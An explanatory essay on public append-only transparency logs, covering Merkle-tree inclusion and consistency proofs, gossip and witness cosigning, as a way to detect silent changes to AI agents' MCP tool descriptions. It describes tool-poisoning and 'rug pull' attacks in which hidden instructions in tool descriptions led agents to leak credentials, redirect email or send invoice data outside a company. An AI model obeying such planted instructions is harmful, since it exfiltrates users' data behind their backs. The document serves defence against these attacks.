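# Public append-only logs for AI agents' tool descriptions and instructions

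## What do agents read from others, and how can it change unnoticed?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as searching files, sending email, or querying a database, and carries them out through other software. People other than the agent's user write much of the text that guides those choices. A company that offers a tool writes a description of it for the model, and a developer writes standing instructions for the whole application. Most of this text is stored on someone else's computer or arrives with a software update, so its author can change it after a user or a security team has reviewed and approved it.

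One possible remedy is a public append-only log, whose operator may add entries but never alter or remove old ones. Outsiders can check that the operator follows this rule. Web browsers have relied on such logs for years to expose wrongly issued website certificates. Whether they would also work for agents depends first on what text agents take from others, who sends it, and what the receiving software does when the text changes.

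### How a tool description reaches the model

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open protocol that AI applications use to obtain and call tools. Anthropic introduced it in late 2024, and its use has grown fast. In July 2026, the protocol's maintainers reported close to half a billion downloads a month of their main developer kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Anthropic counted more than 950 servers in the directory of its Claude applications, with millions of people using them daily (*Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude*, 2026).

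The host is the application that runs the model, such as Claude Desktop or the code editor Visual Studio Code. A server is a program that offers tools. For each server, the host sets up a separate component, called a client, to connect to it. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* describes both local and remote servers. A local server usually serves one client and runs on the user's machine, and its text changes when somebody updates the package. A remote server typically serves many clients and runs on its provider's machines, so the provider can change the text without anyone installing anything.

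To learn what a server offers, the client sends it a request named `tools/list`. The reply contains a tool manifest for each tool: a machine-readable definition with a name, a description, an input format and some optional fields. Here is a harmless manifest for an invented tide service, in the format that Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) prescribes:

```json
{
  "name": "tide_times",
  "description": "Look up today's high and low tides. Use this when the user asks about sailing or beach walks.",
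  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": { "harbour": { "type": "string" } },
    "required": ["harbour"]
  }
}
```

The input schema defines what a call must contain, here the name of a harbour. The host gathers the manifests from all its servers into one registry the model can access. When the user mentions a beach walk, the model generates a call to `tide_times`, the client passes it to the server, and the result comes back as more text.

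The second sentence of that description is already a small instruction, because the model needs some guidance on when to use the tool. But a language model receives commands and reference material alike as text, with no separate channel for each, so a sentence in a tool description can influence it much as a sentence from the user can. The developer Willison (2025) wrote that language models "will trust anything that can send them convincing sounding tokens", tokens being the fragments of text that a model processes. Whoever controls the description therefore has some control over the agent, including over how it uses other servers' tools, since the model reads their descriptions too.

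Tool descriptions are one kind of model-facing instruction, meaning text written for a model to read and act on. Another kind is a skill, a packaged set of instructions that an agent loads for a particular type of task, such as preparing a spreadsheet in a company's house style. Skills can travel over the same connections as tools, since the Model Context Protocol lists an optional extension that lets servers supply structured instructions for agent workflows. A third kind is the system prompt, which an AI company or application developer places before the conversation to set the model's role and limits. Users often never see the system prompt and may never have approved it, so it is especially easy to change without their noticing.

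### One silent change, step by step

Suppose the tide service turns bad, or somebody steals its operator's password.

1. A user adds the server. The host fetches the tool list and shows the user the tool's name and perhaps a summary. The user approves, and the host records the approval.
2. Some weeks later the operator, or the thief, edits the description. The name stays `tide_times`.
3. The host may receive a notice. Under the July 2026 specification a server *should* notify clients when its tool list changes, though only clients that have subscribed, and the notice contains no account of what changed. A client without a subscription picks up the new text when it next fetches the list. (Replies include a hint on how long to keep a cached copy; the specification's example allows five minutes.)
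4. The client fetches the list, the host finds an existing approval for a tool named `tide_times`, and the new text goes to the model.
5. The user asks about the tide, or about something else entirely, and the model acts on a description that nobody on the user's side has read.

This sequence can happen without anyone breaking the protocol's rules on tool lists. Model Context Protocol lets a server's tool list change over time and doesn't require the host to ask the user again when it does. The latest revision didn't add that requirement. The changes listed in Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) include new caching rules for tool lists, but no fingerprinting of definitions and no re-approval. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) makes the host responsible for enforcing consent. The specification also tells implementers to treat descriptions of tool behaviour as untrusted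 unless the server is trusted, but acknowledges that the protocol cannot enforce such principles itself. This advice offers little protection here because it exempts trusted servers, and the tide server was trusted when the user approved it.

Step 4 matters most, and there is direct evidence on it. In *SchemaCaps*, Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026) surveyed eight MCP products (developer kits, host applications and a security scanner). They built a test server that altered a file-reading tool mid-session, dropping a restriction and adding an argument for an outside web address. They ran four of the products against it and judged the others from source code or documentation. None of the six products whose behaviour they could determine asked the user to approve the altered tool. The documentation for the other two, Claude Desktop and the code editor Cursor, describes no such check, but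 the researchers could not observe their behaviour.

Their test changed the input format and left the description alone, so it is only indirect evidence about rewritten descriptions, but some of the reasons they found apply to both kinds of change. Visual Studio Code stores approvals under an identifier derived from the tool's name, and the documentation for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, describes permission rules that match on tool names. In both cases, a new description under an old name would keep the old permission. By contrast, a developer kit from the company Vercel can report any change to a tool, but the developer must switch this check on. The scanner, mcp-scan, compared only descriptions, so it would have caught the rewritten tide text but missed the altered file reader.

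A prompt before each tool call would give the user another chance to notice something odd, but most open-source hosts do not show one by default. *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026) covers 41 of these hosts and reports that 32 have no approval step for an ordinary call, while 7 do. These prompts also show the call rather than the tool's definition, so a user who sees "tide_times, harbour: Dover" does not see what the description now contains.

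### Three disclosures

The security company Invariant Labs drew wide attention to the problem on 1 April 2025 with its *MCP Security Notification*. In it, Luca Beurer-Kellner and Marc Fischer demonstrated what they named tool poisoning, the hiding of malicious instructions in a tool description. They gave Cursor a tool described as adding two numbers. The description also contained instructions to collect private credentials from the user's machine and pass them in an extra argument, and the agent complied. Cursor asked the user to confirm the call, but its dialog did not show the arguments in full. In another experiment, they connected the agent to a trusted email tool and a malicious server. Instructions in the malicious tool's description caused the agent to send every email to the attacker instead of the intended recipient. The attack did not require the agent to call the malicious tool.

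The same notice described the "rug pull", in which a server changes its description after the client has approved it. Both experiments used descriptions that were malicious from the start. The notice based its warning about rug pulls on how MCP works and on a comparison with software package indexes, where attackers had already used the trick.

Four months later the security firm Check Point published *CVE-2025-54136* (Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu, 2025), which describes an attack that relies on changing a configuration after a user has approved it. In Cursor, a configuration file lists a project's MCP servers. Each entry has a name, a command that starts the server, and arguments for that command. Cursor asked the user to approve an entry once, then accepted any entry with that name without asking again. An attacker able to write to a shared code repository could therefore add a harmless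 entry, wait for a colleague to approve it, and replace the command. Cursor would then run the new command each time the colleague opened the project.

In this case the change was to a launch command, which the computer executes directly, so no model had to be fooled. As in step 4, the mistake was attaching the approval to a name instead of to the contents. Check Point reported the flaw on 16 July 2025, and Cursor released a fix, version 1.3, on 29 July. After the fix, any edit to an entry, even one added space, brings up a new approval prompt. The official vulnerability record, MITRE's *Cursor's Modification of MCP Server Definitions Bypasses Manual Re-approvals* (2025), includes a 4 August assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA that lists exploitation as "none".

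In an account dated 30 June 2026, Microsoft (2026) describes a finance team that builds an agent to help analysts with supplier invoices. The team connects it to the company's list of approved suppliers, to email, and to an outside server that checks bank details. The service owner reviews and approves that server without a separate security review. Later, an update to the server leaves the tool's name and user-facing summary unchanged but adds an instruction to its description, telling the agent to gather recent unpaid invoices and include a summary of them in the next request. Where the configuration does not require re-approval, the new description takes effect at once. When an analyst asks a routine question about a supplier, the agent gives a plausible answer but also sends the invoice data outside the company.

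The agent had permission to take each action in that chain, so a default setup may raise no alert, according to Microsoft. Microsoft advises treating tool descriptions as system prompts and reviewing changes to them just as strictly. It describes a general pattern and identifies no victim, but says the pattern reflects techniques observed against enterprise agents during 2026.

### Most changes are innocent

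Blatantly malicious tool descriptions appear to be rare. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, scanned the source code of 14,353 servers from the public MCP registry and found no overtly worded hidden instructions in their tool descriptions. The scan matched text patterns, so it could have missed disguised wording.

Ordinary changes, by contrast, are common. In the servers that *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) tracks, developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools by the latest version and removed another 22.1%. Ameur and colleagues compared successive releases of 39 server packages and counted 2,004 changes to existing tools, of which 807 altered only the description or title.

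Kraishan reports that 40.6% of the 8,900 registry servers with more than one version had changed "silently". The registry stores no tool manifests, so this figure covers changes to a server's own blurb, packages or network address, and a reworded blurb is enough to count. The 370 of these servers that kept their name but moved to a different host address are more worrying. Kraishan thinks most of them were routine migrations, but neither the registry nor a client can distinguish a migration from a takeover. A system that reports every change will therefore probably report mostly honest edits.

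### What a fingerprint can settle

*MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, traces the rug pull to the protocol's lack of any cryptographic check on tool definitions. Hashes and digital signatures would provide one. A hash is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a text. The SHA-256 function, for example, produces 256 bits whether the input is one word or a whole book. The same text always gives the same hash, changing even a comma gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two texts with the same hash, so comparing hashes is as good as comparing the texts. To create a digital signature, the signer's software combines the text with a private key that the signer keeps secret. The signer also publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to verify that the holder of the private key signed exactly that text. A valid signature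 doesn't show that the signer has good intentions, because a dishonest publisher or a thief who has stolen the key can sign a poisoned description.

How far these tools help depends on which of three questions someone is asking.

A host can check on its own whether the text has changed. It stores a hash of the manifest that the user approved and compares it with the hash of whatever the server sends later. This is called pinning, and Invariant Labs recommended it in its original notice.

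A hash can't show whether a description is safe. The poisoned descriptions in Invariant's experiments never changed, so a stored hash would have matched every time, and an honest correction fails the same comparison as a malicious edit. A person or a scanner has to read the text to judge whether it is safe. Even a harmless description doesn't guarantee that the program behind it is harmless. In staged tests by Ameur and colleagues, a server that changed its behaviour but not its input format got past every rule they compared, including pinning.

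A single host cannot tell whether everyone received the same text. A server could send a clean manifest to security researchers and a poisoned one to a chosen company, and each would receive a stable text with a valid signature. The Model Context Protocol forbids a server from varying its tool list between connections but allows the list to vary with the caller's credentials, for example to leave out tools that an account has no right to use. Two customers may therefore have different lists for legitimate reasons, and a dishonest operator can use their credentials to tell them apart. To detect this, recipients have to compare what they received or check it against a record they all share. Ameur and colleagues write that their own software does not cover this case and that detecting it would need a transparency log.

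## How can a log prove that nothing was removed or rewritten?

A shared record is only useful if people can rely on it without trusting whoever keeps it. Because the data sits on the keeper's own machines, outsiders can't prevent the keeper from deleting an embarrassing entry or rewording an old one, but they can set up ways to detect such changes.

Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, showed an efficient way to prove that nothing in a log was removed or rewritten. They assumed that the operator, who writes and signs the whole log, may be dishonest. The operator must therefore prove on request that a particular entry is still in the log and that today's log agrees with an earlier version the operator signed. Crosby and Wallach called these membership proofs and incremental proofs, but they are now usually called inclusion proofs and consistency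 proofs.

A simple way to link a log's entries is a hash chain, in which the operator hashes each new entry together with the previous hash. The latest hash then depends on every entry so far, and changing an old entry would change all the hashes after it. But to confirm that an entry is in the chain, a client (any program that relies on the log, not just an MCP client) has to compute every hash from that entry to the end. Crosby and Wallach calculated that in a log of 80 million events, this takes 40 million hashes on average, or about 800 MB of data. Their prototype arranged the hashes in a tree instead and needed about 3 KB. Adding an entry to a tree takes more work than adding one to a chain, but the prototype still handled 1,750 events a second on a single processor core.

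### Building the tree

In a Merkle tree, the bottom row holds a hash of each entry, and every hash above it covers the two hashes below. The single hash at the top, the root, therefore depends on every entry. Certificate Transparency, the system of public logs for website certificates, uses almost the same tree as Crosby and Wallach. *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013), published as RFC 6962, an experimental specification of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), defines the tree's exact form. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021), published as RFC 9162, keeps the formulas but lets each log choose its hash function, whereas the first version required SHA-256.

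Nothing in the construction depends on certificates. An entry can be any string of bytes, so a tool manifest would do, and Trillian's *Transparent Logging* is a guide to building such logs for arbitrary data. There are two formulas:

```
leaf hash  = H(0x00 || entry)
inner hash = H(0x01 || left hash || right hash)
```

H is the hash function, `||` joins strings end to end, and 0x00 and 0x01 are single bytes with the values 0 and 1.

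These prefixes distinguish entries from inner hashes. Without them, an inner hash would be the hash of a 64-byte string made by joining the two hashes below it. A dishonest operator could then present that string as an entry, and two different lists of entries would have the same root. With the prefixes, the string has one hash as an entry and another as a pair of hashes. The resulting property, second-preimage resistance, means that nobody can feasibly find a second list with the same root.

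The shape of the tree depends only on the number of entries. The left side takes the largest power of two that is smaller than the total, the right side takes the rest, and the same rule then applies within each side. Both specifications work through an example with seven entries, here x0 to x6, of which four go to the left and three to the right:

```
               root
           /          \
       k                  l
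    /     \             /   \
  g         h         i       j
 /  \      /  \      /  \     |
a    b    c    d    e    f    |
|    |    |    |    |    |    |
x0   x1   x2   x3   x4   x5   x6
```

The leaf hashes are a to f and j, with j one row higher because x6 has no partner yet. The second formula gives the other hashes. g covers a and b, h covers c and d, and so on up to the root, which covers k and l. Changing a comma in x2 would change c, and therefore h, k and the root.

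Once a part of the tree is full, it never changes. As the log grows, k remains the hash of the first four entries, and later hashes build on top of it. Crosby and Wallach call such hashes frozen.

### Proving that an entry is in the log

Suppose x0 is the tide service's manifest, and a host wants to know whether it is in the log. The host has the manifest and the root. The operator sends three more hashes, b, h and l, and the host works its way up the tree:

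```
a    = H(0x00 || x0)
g    = H(0x01 || a || b)
k    = H(0x01 || g || h)
root = H(0x01 || k || l)
```

If the last line matches the root that the host already holds, x0 is in the log. The three hashes can come from anyone, unsigned, because a wrong one would produce a different root. An attacker could get an altered manifest past this check only by finding a second input with the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to do that.

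The host also needs the entry's position and the size of the log, since these determine whether each hash in the proof goes on the left or the right. For x3 the proof is c, g and l. The host hashes the entry to get d, then hashes d with c on its left to get h, h with g on its left to get k, and finally k with l on its right. For x6 the proof is only i and k.

An inclusion proof needs at most one hash per level of the tree, and doubling the size of the log adds one level. Thirty levels have room for 2^30 entries, about 1.07 billion, so a proof from a log with a billion entries takes at most 30 hashes, or 960 bytes at 32 bytes each. In *Right to History*, Zhang (2026) measured proof sizes in a log of AI agents' actions. With 10,000 entries, a proof took 448 bytes, or 14 hashes, which fits this arithmetic.

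### Proving that the log only grew

An inclusion proof concerns one entry in one version of the log. To catch removals and rewrites, a client has to compare versions.

Suppose the client saved the root when the log had three entries, and now receives a root for seven. In the three-entry tree, x0 and x1 made up the left side and x2 the right, so the old root was the hash of g and c. The operator sends four hashes: c, d, g and l. The client uses two of them to recalculate the old root and all four to recalculate the new one:

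```
old root = H(0x01 || g || c)

h        = H(0x01 || c || d)
k        = H(0x01 || g || h)
new root = H(0x01 || k || l)
```

Both results must match the roots the client holds. If they do, the first three entries are the same in both versions, because g fixes x0 and x1, c fixes x2, and the client used the same g and c both times. The client does not need to see the entries.

Suppose the operator reworded x1 in the meantime. The new tree then has a different hash in place of g. If the operator sends the original g, the result won't match the new root, and if the operator sends the replacement, the result won't match the old root. Deleting x1 fails in the same way, because x2 would move into its place and change the hash of the first pair.

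Checking a log that has grown from four entries to seven takes only one hash, l, because the client's old root is k, which is still in the new tree. A consistency proof needs at most one hash more than the longest inclusion proof, so for a log of a billion entries it needs at most 31 hashes, or 992 bytes. After a successful check, the client can discard the old root and keep only the new one.

### Checkpoints and roles

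All of this assumes that the client has a genuine root. The operator provides one by signing a checkpoint, a short statement of the log's size and root hash. Certificate Transparency calls this a signed tree head. The format in *Transparency Log Checkpoints* has a signature and three required lines, which give the log's name, the number of entries and the root hash. The sample checkpoint there commits the operator to the exact contents and order of 20,852,163 entries.

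Certificate Transparency's version of the checkpoint also includes the time of signing. The operator has to sign the root again with a new time at set intervals, even if nothing has been added, so a client can tell when an operator keeps serving an old state of the log. An operator could track people by signing a separate checkpoint for each visitor, so RFC 9162 requires every log to declare a limit on how many it will issue in a given period.

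Signatures also turn a failed check into evidence. If two signed checkpoints give the same log and size but different roots, only someone with the operator's private key can have signed them, so the operator cannot plausibly deny signing them. The checkpoint format forbids operators from signing a checkpoint that is inconsistent with an earlier one, and anyone who holds both checkpoints can show that an operator broke this rule.

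Several parties use these proofs. A website certificate is a statement that a public key belongs to a particular website, signed by an organisation called a certificate authority. In Certificate Transparency the work divides like this:

| Role | Task | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Submitter | Sends entries to the log | Usually a certificate authority, though anyone may |
| Log operator | Adds entries, signs checkpoints and supplies proofs | Whoever runs the log server |
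| Client | Demands evidence of logging before relying on a certificate | A web browser |
| Auditor | Checks that separate pieces of information about the log agree | Part of a browser, a separate service, or a monitor |
| Monitor | Reads every new entry and looks for ones that should not be there | A website's owner, or a service acting for many owners |

Auditing takes little work, since an auditor who holds two checkpoints can compare them with a consistency proof of under a kilobyte. Monitoring takes more. For each new checkpoint, a monitor verifies the signature, downloads all the new entries and confirms that they produce the root in the checkpoint. This catches an operator who signs one list of entries and hands out another. The monitor then searches the entries, for example for a certificate that a website's owner never requested. transparency.dev's *Certificate Transparency* describes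 monitors run by companies, by subscription services for website owners, and by individuals.

### A promise in place of a proof

The safest rule for a client would be to accept nothing without an inclusion proof. The cryptography engineer Valsorda describes transparency logs as working this way. Certificate Transparency did not require this, because it would have delayed new certificates. An operator who adds entries in batches can prove that an entry is included only after building and signing the tree that contains it. A certificate authority would have to wait for that before giving a website its certificate, according to the blog Educated Guesswork. With one new tree a day, the average wait would be about twelve hours.

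When the operator accepts a certificate, it immediately returns a signed certificate timestamp (SCT) to the submitter. The SCT is a promise to add the certificate to the tree within a fixed time, called the maximum merge delay. The website sends the SCT to browsers with its certificate or inside it. The browser verifies the signature using the log's public key, so it does not have to contact the log.

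Browsers may therefore accept a certificate before any monitor can find it. In 2013 Laurie and colleagues put the longest such period at one merge delay. The 2021 specification doubles it, because an operator may also answer requests with a checkpoint as old as the merge delay. Suppose the delay is 24 hours and a thief obtains a false certificate at noon on Monday. Without breaking any rule, the operator can add it as late as noon on Tuesday and keep serving a checkpoint from just before then until noon on Wednesday, which hides the certificate from monitors for 48 hours.

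An operator might also break the promise. To check, somebody has to wait until the deadline has passed and then ask for an inclusion proof. If the operator cannot supply one, the SCT is signed evidence of misconduct. Browsers are well placed to ask because they receive the SCTs, but asking reveals to the log's operator which website the user visited. Laurie and colleagues suggested in 2013 that browsers go through a trusted auditor or request proofs for a batch of certificates from around the same time. Under the 2021 version, the website should preferably send the inclusion proof, and an operator who adds an entry immediately should return the proof with the SCT. Neither version requires browsers to demand a proof.

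A dishonest certificate authority and a dishonest log operator could exploit this together. The authority issues a false certificate, and the operator signs an SCT for it but keeps the certificate out of the tree until somebody checks. To make this harder, Laurie and colleagues advise websites to present SCTs from several logs. If browsers require more than one SCT, the authority has to collude with multiple log operators.

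A client that requires an inclusion proof from the start doesn't have to rely on the operator's promise to log the entry later. By the time the client acts, the operator has signed a checkpoint that covers the entry, and any later checkpoint without the entry would be inconsistent with that one. The IETF's *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026), a draft specification, would move web certificates toward this approach. Each certificate authority would keep a log of everything it issues, and a certificate would consist of an inclusion proof and signatures on the log from the authority and from other parties who check it. A client could still accept an entry seconds after it enters the log, before any monitor has had time to read it.

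### What the proofs leave open

Like hashes and signatures, inclusion proofs work equally well for a poisoned tool description and an honest one. Certificate Transparency logs reject certificates that do not trace back to an authority the log accepts. This keeps out spam and shows who issued each certificate, but not whether the certificate is correct. Laurie and colleagues state that the logs do not detect wrongly issued certificates themselves and rely on interested parties, such as website owners, to do so.

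An inclusion proof also does not show that an entry is the latest of its kind. If a log held an old and a new version of the tide manifest, both would have valid proofs, and a client that received the old one could not tell from its proof that a newer one existed. Crosby and Wallach proposed a way to search a log and prove that the results are complete. In their design, each hash in the tree carries a label summarising the entries beneath it, such as whether any of them has a certain flag. The operator can then prove that a list of flagged entries is complete by showing that the skipped parts of the tree contain none. The two Certificate Transparency specifications do not include such labels.

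Somebody also has to check the log because, as Crosby and Wallach put it, "if the log is never examined, then tampering cannot be detected." An operator who knows that nobody will audit a particular checkpoint is free to tamper with the entries it covers. Auditors don't have to check every checkpoint, because random checks would almost certainly expose an operator who cheated regularly. Reading the entries for harmful content is a separate job, and a log can pass every audit even if nobody has done it.

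An operator could also keep two logs under one name, one for the public and one for a chosen victim, and add to both without removing or rewriting anything. All the victim's proofs would succeed. In 2013 Laurie and colleagues called their logs "untrusted" because they expected clients to exchange checkpoints, which would expose the split view. In the 2021 version, Laurie and colleagues say that this exchange is still an active area of research, and conclude that for now each log must be treated as a trusted third party.

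## What if the log shows different people different histories?

Suppose a log of tool manifests has three entries, x0 to x2, and its operator is secretly working with whoever poisoned the tide service. The operator makes a copy of the log, then adds the honest tide manifest to one copy and the poisoned manifest to the other:

```
public branch:    x0   x1   x2   honest manifest     root P
victim's branch:  x0   x1   x2   poisoned manifest   root V
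```

The operator signs a checkpoint for each branch. The victim's host receives the poisoned manifest, an inclusion proof and the checkpoint with root V, and all the checks pass. If the host saved an earlier checkpoint from when the log had three entries, the consistency proof is also valid, because the victim's branch grew from those entries. Security researchers who read the log receive the public branch, which also passes every check but doesn't contain the poisoned manifest. The operator can then add the same new entries to both branches and supply valid proofs for each.

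*Gyokuro* (2026) describes the same trick with web certificates. The log's operator gives browsers a copy of the log that contains a false certificate and gives monitors a copy without it. Neither side can discover this alone, because neither has received anything invalid. The operator could even keep a separate log for each client, as Meiklejohn, Kalinnikov and colleagues point out in *Think Global, Act Local* (2020).

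The false branch can never rejoin the public one. A consistency proof from root V to a later public checkpoint would require the public tree to contain the poisoned manifest, which it doesn't. The operator therefore has to keep the victim on the false branch for as long as the victim still has a checkpoint from it.

### What it takes to notice

To expose the split, someone who was shown one history has to compare checkpoints with someone who was shown the other, over a channel that the log's operator does not control. For example, if both checkpoints cover four entries, their two different signed roots are enough to prove the split.

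The comparison is harder if the victim's checkpoint covers four entries and the researcher's covers seven. They can ask the operator for a consistency proof, which the operator cannot produce, but the operator can pretend to be offline. *Efficient Gossip Protocols for Verifying the Consistency of Certificate Logs* (Chuat, Szalachowski and colleagues, 2015) points out that an unanswered request is no evidence of malice. It suggests that other participants repeat the request, so that a real refusal becomes a strong signal. A monitor with a full copy of the public log doesn't need the operator's help, because it can calculate the root of the first four entries and show that the victim's signed root is different.

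The comparison must also include someone outside the group being deceived. If a whole company is shown the false history, its laptops' copies of the log will all match. *VCT* (2026) proposes gossip among a single user's devices to detect an AI provider that gives them conflicting records of the user's conversations. That suits a private record, but it would not expose a tool provider who sent the same poisoned description to all of one user's devices. *Fortress* (2026) examines whether wider existing links, between messaging contacts or between software publishers and their users, could replace a dedicated gossip system.

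### Gossip through web servers

Gossip is the exchange of checkpoints among clients and other parties to expose a split view. Browsers rarely communicate directly, but they visit many of the same websites, so Chuat and colleagues proposed having web servers relay checkpoints between them. Each browser keeps the largest checkpoint it has seen, meaning the one that covers the most entries, and sends it with its ordinary encrypted web requests. The server replies with its own. If the sizes differ, both sides ask the log's operator for a consistency proof, then keep the larger checkpoint and discard the smaller. Discarding the smaller one is safe because, once the two are known to be consistent, the larger one will expose any conflict that the smaller one would have.

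In a second version of the protocol, browsers and servers also passed on the consistency proofs. Chuat and colleagues simulated a year of web traffic in 112 countries, with 0.1% of internet users (about 2.5 million) taking part. The first version caused extra requests to the log equal to 8.58% of the participants' encrypted connections, and the second cut this to 0.0058%. With the second version, about 70% of participating browsers had a checkpoint from the past 24 hours. Without gossip, among browsers that remembered which certificates they had already checked, more than 78% were over a day out of date. The simulation measured how well checkpoints spread and did not include attacks.

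The method works only if a deceived browser eventually reaches an honest, participating server. An attacker who controls the victim's internet connection can try to prevent this. Chuat and colleagues considered a government that intercepts all of a country's traffic, and thought it very likely that somebody would carry a device abroad and expose the attack.

Sharing checkpoints also helps an operator who tracks people by signing a separate checkpoint for each person. *Gossiping in CT* (Nordberg, Gillmor and Ritter, 2018), a draft IETF standard, proposed limiting this tracking by having browsers ignore checkpoints more than 14 days old and logs that issued more than one checkpoint an hour. That leaves at most 336 usable checkpoints per log.

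Their draft combined three channels. Browsers would exchange checkpoints through websites, much as Chuat and colleagues had proposed. Browsers would also return certificates and SCTs (the log operators' signed promises to add a certificate) to the websites that had sent them, and the websites would forward these to auditors. Third, users willing to share their browsing history could report directly to an auditor they trusted.

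Returning an SCT to the website it came from can reveal a user's new location, even though the website already knows about the original visit. IETF's *AD Review* of an earlier version of the draft by Nordberg and colleagues describes someone who visits a website at home, then opens the browser at work without going back to it. If the browser sent its feedback anyway, the website could link the two locations. The 2018 version allows feedback only while the user is browsing the website. It expired in July 2018, and the IETF lists the draft as no longer active.

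### Why browsers hardly ever gossiped

Meiklejohn and colleagues quote a study that found "next to no deployment in the wild" of any gossip protocol by 2020. They attribute this to the need to change large parts of the internet's infrastructure or to coordinate many participants. Direct exchange between clients would avoid the web servers, but it isn't clear how clients would find each other, and Meiklejohn and colleagues doubt it would scale.

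Few websites made the necessary changes. *SoK* (Meiklejohn, DeBlasio and colleagues, 2022), a survey by Google researchers of ways to audit SCTs, cites a measurement that at most 0.015% of domains had set up the addresses where browsers were supposed to send feedback. Websites are generally slow to adopt new security features, and this one would have required storage and maintenance to catch a rare kind of attack.

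That can't be the whole explanation, though, because a few very popular websites might have been enough. In the simulation by Chuat and colleagues, checkpoints spread almost as well when google.com was the only server taking part, with about 64% of browsers having one from the past day. Nordberg and colleagues likewise expected the exchange of checkpoints to work with a minority of servers.

The remaining obstacle was privacy, because swapping checkpoints protects a browser only if it also asks for inclusion proofs, and those requests reveal which websites its user visits. Nordberg and colleagues suggested sending the requests through the domain name system (DNS), which browsers already use to look up website addresses, or through an anonymity network such as Tor. But DNS requests can expose the same information to others on the network, and by 2022 Google no longer seemed to be pursuing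 the DNS approach. A browser could pass on checkpoints without asking for proofs, but this would help others without directly benefiting its own user.

### Chrome's spot checks

Chrome instead checks a small sample of SCTs against Google's own copies of the logs. This practice, called SCT auditing, is mainly meant to find certificates that an operator promised to log but didn't. It can also reveal a split view, because a certificate that exists only on a victim's branch will be missing from Google's copy.

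With the default settings, Chrome picks an SCT from the website's certificate in about one in 10,000 connections. If the SCT is not on a preloaded list of 1,024 popular ones, Chrome sends Google a short piece from the start of its hash, according to the source code of Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome. Google returns the known hashes that start with that piece, and Chrome looks for the SCT's full hash among them. If the hash is missing when it should be there, Chrome uploads the certificate and the website's name. Each browser can make at most three such uploads in total.

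Users who choose Enhanced Safe Browsing, a setting that already shares browsing data with Google, skip the lookup and upload their sampled certificates directly. Users who turn Safe Browsing off don't take part, according to a 2023 reply by Joe DeBlasio of Chrome's Certificate Transparency team in the thread *How does the certificate transparency check in Chrome work?* (Wang, 2022). Google began auditing with the Enhanced group in March 2021 and announced the design for default users that June, in *Chrome's next stage of SCT auditing* (DeBlasio, 2021). In April 2022, Chrome stopped requiring every certificate to be in a Google-run log. *Chrome Removes "One Google Log" Requirement from Its CT Policy* (Ristić, 2022) connects this change to the new audits.

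Certificate Transparency depends on trusting Google, which runs logs, makes the Chrome browser and does the auditing. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (2026) analyses this arrangement with a formal model. A dishonest log operator can still hide a certificate, but an honest auditor who receives the certificate's signed certificate timestamp (SCT) can hold the operator accountable. If the auditor ignores the report, the operator is not held accountable.

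The sampling also limits what the audits can catch. If an attacker uses a false certificate on 100 connections, the chance that Chrome will check any of them is at most about 1%. In the thread *Questions about SCT Auditing in Chrome* (Lehmkuhl, 2024), DeBlasio wrote that the auditor "isn't an effective tool against a targeted attack", though it works well for catching accidental failures. His colleague Chris Thompson reported that it had found certificates missing from logs, most recently from Sabre 2025h1. Catching targeted attacks would require raising the sampling rate by several orders of magnitude.

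That is hard to do without weakening privacy. Sending only part of a hash is supposed to hide the user's SCT among many others. Ryan Lehmkuhl, a doctoral student at MIT, pointed out in the same thread that over 95% of page loads go to the million most popular domains, and calculated that a lookup therefore typically hides the website among only two candidates. DeBlasio agreed that the team had overlooked this, but considered the harm small because lookups are rare and carry no login details.

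The 2022 survey found no better method ready for use. Browsers can't keep their own copies of the logs, because even the hashes alone of the 5.8 billion certificates then in active logs would take up 185.6 GB. Cryptographers have designed lookups that hide the client's query from the server, but these typically need two identical servers that do not collude. Meiklejohn and colleagues explain that these lookups can also reveal the certificate indirectly. A malicious operator can sign a new checkpoint for every proof, so when the browser checks that checkpoint against an older one for consistency, its request identifies the certificate.

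Whoever finds that a certificate is missing from the log also has to report it. In one scheme, the browser proves to an auditor that some certificate is missing without revealing which one. This protects the user's privacy but leaves the auditor with nothing specific to investigate.

### Witnesses who sign first

Gossip and audits look for a split view after the client has already relied on the log. Syta, Tamas and colleagues (2015), in *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning*, proposed putting the comparison first. Independent parties called witnesses remember the log's last checkpoint and sign a new one only if it extends the old. Applied to a log of tool manifests, it would work like this:

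1. The log's operator sends each witness the new checkpoint and a consistency proof from the last one that the witness saw.
2. The witness verifies the operator's signature and the proof. If both are valid, it signs the checkpoint and remembers it. Otherwise it refuses.
3. The operator attaches the witnesses' signatures, or cosignatures, to the checkpoint.
4. The host receives the manifest, the inclusion proof and the cosigned checkpoint together. It accepts them only if enough witnesses from its own list have signed.

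In the example at the start of this section, a witness that had signed root P would refuse to sign root V. The operator would then need help from other witnesses to show the victim an acceptable checkpoint.

The host contacts nobody in step 4, so it doesn't reveal what it is checking. This also makes witnessing useful against an attacker who controls the victim's internet connection, because the attacker can block gossip messages and audit reports but can't produce the missing signatures that way. However, clients have to trust that enough witnesses are honest, and a witness vouches only for the log's consistency, not for what its entries contain.

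Syta and colleagues wanted thousands of witnesses, so they combined all the cosignatures into one about as short as a single signature. In their tests, more than 8,000 simulated witnesses signed a statement in about two seconds, while collecting signatures separately became impractical beyond about 256 witnesses. They also added witnessing to Google's certificate log software by changing 315 lines of code, but browsers would have gained little from this because they checked only SCTs, not the cosigned checkpoints.

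Meiklejohn and colleagues chose a simpler design in 2020, with fewer witnesses that don't communicate with each other. Each witness signs checkpoints separately, and clients collect the signatures, so witnesses can see which log a client uses, though not which entry. In simulations, a new checkpoint gained enough signatures in under half a second when witnesses were reliable, and in about three seconds when a quarter of them were dishonest and the rest were sometimes offline.

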